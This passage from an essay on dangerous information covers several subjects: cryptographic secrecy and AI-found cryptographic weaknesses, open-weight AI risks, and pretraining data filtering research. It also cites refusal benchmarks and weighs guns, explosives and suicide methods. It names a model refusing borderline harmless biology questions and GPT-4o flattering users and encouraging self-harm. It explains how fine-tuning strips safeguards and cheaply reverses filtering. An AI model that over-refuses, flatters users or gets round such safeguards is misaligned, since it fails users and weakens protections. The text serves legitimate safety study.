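| A practical system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

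GCHQ did not reveal any of this until 1997. It had made little use of the ideas, so the secrecy mainly delayed a useful protection for everyone else by a few years. Public-key cryptography is hardly dangerous information in Müller's sense, though spy agencies had reason to dislike it. The case is better evidence of how long a mathematical secret can last when few people are working on the subject.

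A method of attack stayed secret for much longer. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher that later became a US government standard discovered *differential cryptanalysis*, a powerful way to break many ciphers. They made their cipher resist it and, after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, kept the method secret. The NSA already knew about it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it in 1990, 16 years after IBM's discovery. In the meantime, designers who didn't know the method produced ciphers that it could break, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL.

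These cases probably make rediscovery look quicker than it usually is. We can measure the gap only when the second discovery has happened and the first discoverer has revealed the secret. A weakness that one agency found in 1974 and nobody has found since would not be counted.

### The NSA's dispute with academics

The American academics working on cryptography soon came into conflict with the NSA. In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, warning that papers at a forthcoming conference might break the law on arms exports. He said he was writing as a private citizen. Stanford University's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than his students, so Hellman presented his students' papers for them, and nobody prosecuted him.

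The following year, the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. He argued that open research could show foreign governments how to protect their messages or expose weaknesses in American ones. In 1981, a study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel recommended voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the agency before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers cooperated anyway.

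Under voluntary review, the agency could try to persuade authors but could not stop a paper from getting out. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online. The arrangement also did not cover researchers abroad, such as Biham and Shamir, who were working in Israel.

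### The weaknesses withheld in December 2026

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not identify the companies or the cryptography, and they said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

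The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed a faster move in their own statement (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

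On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They are also unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published five days earlier on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards.

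The companies withheld nearly everything else. They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and they promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

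Outsiders therefore have to take much of this on trust, though the British government, which the NSA had briefed, has offered some confirmation. The chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much tighter controls. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a copy of the Reuters report, relies on two unnamed sources for three proposals:

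- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking.

The sources also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

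Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

#### What the two separate finds show

Academics took two to six years to catch up with GCHQ, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses within "recent months". If either company had kept its finding completely secret, the other would still have had its own. This supports the view that withholding cannot work for long once several groups have strong AI models.

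But the companies did not say that they had found the *same* weakness. If they found different ones, nobody has rediscovered anything yet. But that would suggest there are several weaknesses to find, so an attacker would not need to repeat either company's work.

The two companies are also unusually alike. Both have some of the world's strongest models and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so they can make similar discoveries at about the same time while everyone else is still a year behind. Knowing the time between the two discoveries might help outsiders judge whether that happened here, but the companies are keeping the dates secret. That is probably sensible, since rivals might also use the dates to judge how hard the work is.

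#### How much the announcement gave away

The announcement is an idea hazard, because a code-breaker now knows that there is something to find and that AI can find it. Szilard wanted to keep even this kind of general information about fission secret.

Some of this was already public. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. The official confirmation removed the uncertainty, which would make it easier for a foreign laboratory to justify using a large amount of computing power on the search.

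People soon tried to work out the rest. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collected public guesses from several well-known experts about which algorithms were affected. One expert based his guess on the pattern of the NSA's own advice. The guesses may be wrong, but they show how hard it is to tell people what to replace without hinting at what is broken.

Withholding the details also caused problems. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, worried that frightened organisations would rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline. Even careful preparation can set off rumours. In late November, a group of respected cryptographers launched a website and promised a statement on what turned out to be Anthropic's lattice papers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that the group was meant to give calm advice, but its existence fuelled the speculation.

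Avoiding an announcement altogether would have been hard, because millions of organisations have to replace their encryption and few would hurry without being told why.

### Comparing rediscovery with repair

Whether to withhold a discovery depends largely on how long someone hostile is expected to take to find the same thing and how long defenders need to protect themselves. If rediscovery will probably take much longer than the defence, defenders can finish first. If rediscovery will probably take a few days and the defence takes ten years, withholding achieves little.

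In the cryptography case, a defence already exists. The US standards agency NIST has been issuing post-quantum standards since 2024, as Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, notes. What remains is to install them, and the published targets vary a lot:

| Systems | Target for the move | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
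| Those following Google's recommended deadline | 2029 | 2 to 3 years |
| US agencies' most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for digital signatures | 3 to 5 years |
| The rest of US agencies' systems | 2035 | 8 to 9 years |

The official deadlines predate the December warning, and NIST has said it will soon bring forward its timetable for retiring the older methods.

Estimates of the time to rediscovery are much shorter than most of these. One of Reuters' sources said that some people put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the gap nearer to 12 months, and thought that halting the work at the top three labs would gain between a few months and two years. These are all guesses about AI in general, and finding one particular weakness might take more or less time. But if they are roughly right, OpenAI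 and Anthropic may finish before someone else finds the weakness, while most government agencies won't.

Delay still helps, because each system becomes safer as soon as its owner upgrades it. Suppose organisations replace their encryption at a steady rate over three years. If an attacker finds the weakness after one year, a third of the systems will already be safe, including the most important ones if those were upgraded first. The delay would not have protected any of them if there had been no replacement to install.

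Delay does less for messages that people have already sent. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem, which he devised with quantum computers in mind. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break it. Some secrets will come out too early if:

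x + y > z

A hospital that needs ten years of secrecy for its records and three years to upgrade would need the old encryption to hold for 13 years. Withholding the discovery of a mathematical weakness in that encryption is unlikely to protect the records for that long.

#### Why the average can mislead

An expected time to rediscovery that is slightly longer than the repair time gives less safety than it seems to. Suppose that hostile groups make the discovery at an average rate of *r* times a year, with the same chance every month, and that defenders need *D* years. The chance that nobody hostile finds it in time is:

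e^(−rD)

If the expected wait before someone else makes the discovery is three years and the repair takes three years, the chance of finishing the repair first is only about 37%. For a 90% chance, the expected wait would have to be more than nine times as long as the repair.

The formula also helps in deciding whether to announce that a weakness exists. A warning raises *r* because attackers search harder, but it lowers *D* because defenders hurry. Suppose that without a warning the expected wait before attackers find the weakness is four years and the repair takes six. The chance of finishing in time is about 22%. If a warning doubles the rate of discovery but cuts the repair to two years, the chance rises to about 37%. If it quadruples the rate and the repair still takes two years, the chance falls to about 14%. So a warning helps if it shortens the repair by a larger factor than it speeds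 up the search.

A steady rate of discovery is a better assumption for a few mathematicians waiting for a good idea than for AI, because models keep improving and several laboratories may become able to find the same weakness at almost the same time. Defenders would then have a deadline for fixing it, even if nobody knows the date, and they may not notice when it passes. Mowshowitz expects that China would use such a discovery quietly for spying and avoid visible damage.

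Some discoveries create dangers that cannot be fixed. The physicists of 1940 had no defence against an atomic bomb, so a delay was useful to them only if the war ended before the enemy built one or their own side built one first.

### Stopping the research itself

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports withholding results but objects to the further step of pausing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She thinks researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, particularly when people need time to respond. But she argues that cryptography has become strong because people keep trying to break it, and that mathematical discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption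 products, which gives her a stake in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

The NSA has not publicly explained the pause. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

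Theft and rediscovery call for different responses. A pause makes sense if theft is likely and the companies already know enough to tell people to upgrade, because a foreign agency that steals a finished attack doesn't have to rediscover it. Goldwasser's argument is about rediscovery, which a pause at three American companies can't prevent. Soghoian made much the same point to Reuters, saying there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But a year's lead would be enough if the most important systems could upgrade in that time.

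The stronger objection is that a pause leaves defenders knowing less. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed. For example, Anthropic's November papers did not break the replacement standards, but the company said its results "lower our long-term confidence" in the kind of mathematics some of those standards use. If the new methods have a serious flaw, it would be much better to find it before everyone has finished installing them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make these decisions, but he also says that designers have to look for attacks to make new algorithms resistant.

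Continuing the research under tight security and withholding only the attacks would address more of these concerns than a long pause would. The NSA's proposals could develop into a similar arrangement, but requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign experts at American AI companies. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

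The proposed first look also gives the NSA a conflict of interest. The agency protects American systems, but it also breaks other people's codes, and a weakness is useful to its code-breakers only until everyone has upgraded. Under the voluntary system of 1981, an author who distrusted the agency's reasons could publish anyway.

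## AI models as carriers of dangerous information

Keeping a document off the Internet achieves little if an AI model has already learned what is in it. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and stores the result as a file of numbers called *weights* or *parameters*. Nobody can read a weapon design by opening this file, but anyone who can run the model can get information out of it by asking questions.

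### How a model differs from a document

A printed manual has the same text for every reader, and a reader who gets stuck has to look for help elsewhere. Someone using an AI model can instead describe the problem, ask for a simpler explanation and keep asking until the answer makes sense.

A model can also combine facts that nobody has put in one place. Chan and colleagues mention a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots suggested possible pandemic pathogens, and ways of obtaining them, within an hour. Most of the facts were probably public, but a student working alone would have had to find them and work out how they fit together. Models can create attention hazards as well as data hazards, because a user can ask which public facts matter.

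How much a model helps depends on what the user already knows. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. An expert in a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps, while a specialist mostly gains speed and breadth. The same flexibility helps ordinary research. For example, junior researchers successfully edited genes using CRISPR-GPT, a system that plans gene-editing experiments.

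Models are also harder to censor than documents. An editor can cut three paragraphs from a paper, but what a model learned from those paragraphs is mixed in with everything else it learned, across billions of numbers. Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions, but this usually leaves the knowledge in place.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The company that runs a *hosted* model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send their questions over the Internet. The company can check who its customers are, block some requests, keep a log and close accounts. In September 2026, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company had blocked the chats voluntarily. If the scientists had run an open-weight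 model on their own machines, its developer would never have known. (The price of this protection is that a company can see what all its customers ask.)

A company can also withdraw a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. The company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. One person can download a model several times, but if 3 million people had copies and 99.99% of them deleted theirs, 300 would still have one.

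Open-weight models are easy to alter as well as copy. Users can leave out any separate filter that came with the model and make the model less likely to refuse requests by training it further (*fine-tuning*). Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. This is another case of technique propagation, because one skilled person can alter a model and everyone else can download the result.

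Running the model may still be a barrier. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) think the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and alter (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). But some smaller models run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

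#### A lead of a few months

Restricting a hosted model gives defenders a head start only until an open-weight model matches it. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The gap in biology may be small too. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

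Four to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes an attempt to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. This is a sensible test, but it covers only the methods the developer thought of, and the developer can't take the model back if someone later finds a better one.

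### Models that never learn the information

If a model's knowledge is hard to remove, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering a model's training text.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms that are common in writing about dangerous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the main collection. A small AI model then checked the rest and removed those that looked hazardous. This second stage took 0.83% as much computing as training the language model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, including a good deal of harmless biology.

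The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words) of filtered or unfiltered text. To avoid handling real hazards, they tested the models with questions on harmless facts from related areas of biology. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. They dropped the questions that models could guess. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

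The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training data. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. In the experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the older safeguards but had no effect on the filtering. The many users who adapt a model for their own work could therefore remove the older safeguards without intending to.

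#### How much protection this gives

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing, provided the attacker already had suitable text.

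Getting that text may be the harder part. The harmless collection that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests, and they expect a hazardous one to require more expertise. They also decided not to release the documents their filter had removed, which together could have been an attention hazard.

The filter also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers gave the models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects made it much harder to get answers this way, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood every attack.

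O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. That is true of an expert, but a beginner who finds the paper might still need help understanding it, and explaining documents is one of the things models do best.

The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. A company could train the model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model retrieve it only for trusted scientists.

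Filtering seems to work for precise scientific facts that appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Casper and colleagues also doubt that it can cleanly separate attack from defence in computer security, because both depend on much the same skills.

Later filters are more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which kept more of the useful text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, the filtering set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

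### Filtering in protein models

Some biological models learn from protein sequences instead of written text. They can predict how a mutation will change a protein, which helps people design drugs and might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the weights.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data of such models. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, following the design of a widely used model called ESM-2. They scored each version by the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of what mutations do. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. The filter therefore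 limited the models' ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, as intended, and did so more strongly in larger models.

However, the protection was uneven, because most of the measured loss came from a single family of viruses. It was also cheap to undo. The researchers restored nearly all the lost ability by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins, which took $47 to $79 of computing for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, which could eventually make a difference, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about $8,000.

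The data would not be hard to find either, since most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Something similar had happened with Evo 2, a model of whole genomes whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers restored some of what was missing by fine-tuning the model on the genomes of 110 such viruses.

More encouragingly, the models seemed to become good at predicting the proteins of a virus family only if they were trained on examples from that family. Controls on newly created data, like the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, could therefore work better than filtering data that anyone can download. But all these scores measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert them into a risk of harm.

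Maiwald and colleagues recognised that their conclusion could be an information hazard, because people could learn from it that a common safeguard is cheap to reverse. They accepted this risk, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and published to show that other safeguards are needed. To avoid what he calls a data hazard, they withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code.

### DETER

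In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi reported in *DETER* a way to make filtering harder to undo. Each ordinary training step adjusts a model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text, again using medicine as a stand-in. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

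They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed with DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
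| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The models remained almost as good at predicting general text, though they lost some knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

The rising ratio is promising, but the amounts are tiny. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 2.09 million tokens is about as much text as 16 books of 100,000 words. Filtering alone resisted less than one such book's worth. Filtering resisted about 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but that experiment measured answers to test questions, so the two figures aren't comparable. Every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed. The best open-weight models are also far larger than one billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the trend continues at that size or holds for truly hazardous subjects.

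### Deciding what a model should not tell people

Anyone who builds a filter has to decide what it should catch. The most detailed public attempt to do this for biology is BioTIER, a test that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released in July 2026. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort biological content into three sets and recommend a different rule for each:

| Content | Test questions | Who should get an answer |
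|---|---|---|
| A narrow group of topics that could lead to catastrophe, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test the safeguards |
| Useful research with notable potential for misuse, such as detailed methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Ordinary biology, and general or well-known facts about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

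They also recommend leaving the catastrophic topics out of training data altogether.

BioTIER is close to a working definition of dangerous information. Müller gave a principle and a few examples, whereas BioTIER has 542 questions that a developer can run. It also allows for limited circulation, since verified scientists are much like the specialists Müller wanted to keep. It takes account of detail too, so a general question about a risky subject can be acceptable when a request for a working method is not.

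The boundaries still depend on the judgement of the fifteen experts who wrote the questions and the reviewers who had to agree on each one. Other experts might have set them differently. Most readers can't check them, because SecureBio shares the questions only with people who have a legitimate reason to evaluate models. Marshall and colleagues reported that most models answered every question on one catastrophic topic, but did not name the topic.

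#### How models did on the test

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models under the conditions an ordinary user would have, so the right response to the first two sets of questions was to refuse. Refusal rates on those sets ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the harmless questions it refused were borderline.

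A model could become more cautious without becoming less useful. When the researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no change on the harmless questions. Google could make that improvement because it hosts the model. But hosted models can also get worse without their users knowing. The refusal rate of GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over a similar period.

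All the open-weight models had refusal rates in the lower half of the range, and the best of them refused 47.1% of the questions it should have refused. The most permissive model overall answered 95% of those questions. One company's caution protects people much less if an equally capable model elsewhere will answer the same question.

These figures show what models refuse, not how much they would help an attacker. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or test deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. For an open-weight model, even a perfect refusal rate would be weak evidence of safety, because users can train the refusals away, so what the model has learned matters more.

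The middle set is the hardest to put into practice, because a company needs one model for verified scientists and another for everyone else. Training each separately would be expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which confines what the model learns about sensitive subjects such as virology to separate modules during a single training run. The developer can then remove a module to get a model that behaves much as if it had never been trained on that subject. Producing five versions this way cost a fifth as much as training each on its own filtered data. A developer might keep the full version on its own computers and release the weights of the reduced one.

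### The case for open weights

Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, think openness has large benefits. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model for flaws and check its developer's claims. Researchers who study how models work internally often need the weights, and researchers with little money can build on a model they could not afford to train. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study what filtering does.

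The independence that open-weight models give their users may matter even more. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, people can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect, and nobody can cut off their access. This addresses many of the complaints about gatekeepers, and the benefits are largest for the people that vetting schemes tend to miss, such as researchers in poorer countries.

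The best reply is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, while a developer who withholds them can still release them later. Tse and colleagues accept this and want open-weight developers to act on earlier warning signs than companies with hosted models, which can use monitoring and restricted access to reduce some of the risk. An open model would also keep most of its benefits if it lacked a small amount of hazardous knowledge. A hospital that wants help with patients' records, for example, doesn't need a model trained on research into making viruses spread more easily.

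This reply works less well for computer security. A model that can't find flaws is of little use to the people who have to fix them, and Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can respond faster with a model they run themselves. In such cases the decision is mostly about when to release the model, since a few months of restricted access may let defenders repair the worst flaws before everyone has the same tool.

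One developer's restraint also does little if another developer releases a similar model. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. In a July 2026 speech, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

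Developers can argue that releasing a model adds little risk because a similar one is already available. Each may be right. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest open one, a series of small steps could give everyone an ability that no developer would have released all at once.

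## Which cases fall in the category

BioTIER sorts questions about biology by who should get an answer. Müller's category needs a similar sorting for everything else, because bomb manuals, gun designs and suicide methods differ as much from one another as they do from virus research. Five questions do most of the work:

1. How much harm could one misuse do?
2. How rare are good uses?
3. How much does the information add to what people could already find or do?
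4. Is there a defence, and how soon can people put it in place?
5. Can anyone still contain the information?

The answers don't add up to a score, because some can outweigh others. A misuse that could kill millions of people can outweigh many good uses, and a document that adds nothing new is hardly worth restricting, whatever it describes. Whether the information can still be contained mostly affects what to do about it. Instructions for making a lethal virus would still be dangerous after they had leaked, even if it was too late to withhold them.

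| Case | Harm from one misuse | Good uses | What it adds | Defence | Containment | In the category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for a pandemic virus | Possibly millions of deaths | Few, but important for vaccines | A lot, for someone with laboratory skills | Months or years away | Possible for new findings | Yes |
| Design of an atomic bomb | Tens of thousands of deaths or more | Disputed | Little without uranium or plutonium | Control of materials | Too late for the basics | Yes, for the finer details |
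| General manuals on explosives | Up to hundreds of deaths | Many, such as mining | Little | Controls on some ingredients | Too late | Mostly no |
| Instructions for sabotaging railways | From a delay to many deaths | Very few | Some, for people outside the trade | Track inspections, in part | Poor once copied | Probably |
| Printable gun files | Usually one or a few deaths | Some, where making guns is legal | Most where guns are hard to buy | Controls on ammunition | Too late for existing files | Depends on the country |
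| Detailed suicide methods | One death, with many readers at risk | Few | Enough to change what some people do | Crisis support and limits on means | Partial | Yes |
| AI research results that would speed up rivals | Indirect and uncertain | Many | Hard for outsiders to judge | None agreed | Possible for a while | Partly |
| Child sexual abuse images | Severe harm to the child depicted | Almost none outside police work | Not the main objection | Finding and protecting victims | Poor | No, the main objection is different |
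| Extremist propaganda | Indirect | Research and reporting | Motive more than means | Counter-argument, slowly | Poor | No, unless it includes instructions |

An unrepaired software flaw and the cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026 belong in the category only until people have installed a defence. The H5N1 papers are harder to place, because health officials needed the same details an attacker would. *The Progressive*'s article described a terrible weapon but could have helped only a state to build it.

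### Explosives and weapons of mass destruction

American law does not separate these cases by how much harm they could cause. The ban on teaching bomb-making, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, covers explosives, "destructive devices" and "weapons of mass destruction". As the Congressional Research Service explains, every destructive device also counts as a weapon of mass destruction, so the latter term covers both a grenade and a nuclear bomb. The maximum sentence for teaching someone to make either is 20 years.

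The five questions separate them easily. Miners, farmers and demolition crews use explosives every day, and somebody has to teach them. The Justice Department's 1997 study found so many manuals in print that its committee named several in a public report. Holland points out that the committee first considered whether naming them would help bombers, and decided it would add no risk. Esvelt chose not to name papers on viruses, which is reasonable if those papers are harder to find.

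A general explosives manual falls mostly outside the category. Teaching someone how to use explosives in a specific planned attack is different, because it adds much more to the danger and has no good use.

### Printable guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas gun-rights group, posted files for making a mostly plastic pistol on a 3D printer. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times within days. The US State Department then intervened, treating the posting of such technical data as an arms export, according to Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules*. The group took the files down and sued.

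In 2016, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the export rules while the case continued. It reasoned that national security "might be permanently harmed", whereas the group's rights would be harmed only temporarily. Judge Warren had compared the risks in much the same way in *The Progressive*'s case. The appeals court did not decide whether the files were free speech.

Since 2020, the US Commerce Department has required a licence for posting files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. In 2018, New Jersey limited the circulation of such files by making it a crime to give them to people in the state who aren't registered or licensed gun makers. Neither rule removes the copies people already have.

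A New York law signed in 2026 could instead require 3D printers sold in the state to include technology that blocks them from making guns. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) called the law the first of its kind and reported that California was considering a similar rule. About a third of US states already ban or regulate home-made guns without serial numbers, but those laws apply to the people who make the guns.

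The blocking may not work. A printer would have to recognise a gun part from its shape, and someone could alter the shape, much as people altered the Christchurch video. A looser match would block more harmless objects. In an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, Mir (2026) objects that the law puts surveillance and censorship into a tool that artists, researchers and hobbyists use. Mir also fears that other states will copy the law before New York's rules take effect.

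In August 2026, a federal judge in Texas also limited the government's power to decide when an unfinished gun part counts as a firearm. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), the order protects Defense Distributed and the members of a gun-rights foundation. It does not deal with the files.

The danger of files for printing guns depends heavily on where the reader lives. Most adults in Texas can buy a better gun in a shop, so a file mainly helps people who would fail a background check. It adds much more in Britain or Japan, where guns are harder to buy. Even there, a home-made gun may be unreliable. In October 2019, a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with home-made guns, some of which had printed parts. He killed two people nearby, but his guns jammed repeatedly. Better designs would make such failures less common.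 Still, the case for restricting these files is weaker than it is for a virus, because one gun can't kill millions of people.

### Detailed suicide methods

Most dangerous information could help a reader harm other people, but detailed information about suicide methods mainly endangers the reader. Someone who objects only to harming others might therefore leave it out of the category. However, many suicidal crises pass, so withholding a method for a while can save someone who would later be glad to have survived. About nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

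In the formula for the chance of at least one misuse, *p* is also much higher for suicide methods than for nuclear weapons. Many of the people who search for a suicide method are in distress, and they don't need a laboratory or a team to act on what they find.

Some evidence suggests that the details matter. In 1993, Peter Marzuk and colleagues studied suicides in New York City after a best-selling book recommended a particular method. Deaths by that method rose from 8 in the year before publication to 33 in the year after, and investigators found a copy of the book at the scene of 9 of them. But total suicides did not rise significantly, so many of these people may have switched from another method. Other evidence suggests that people don't always switch. When Britain removed a common means of suicide from homes in the 1960s and early 1970s, suicides in England and Wales fell by about a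 third.

Coroners, doctors and suicide-prevention researchers need information about suicide methods, but they can get it from professional sources. A news report can discuss suicide and tell readers where to find help without describing how anyone died.

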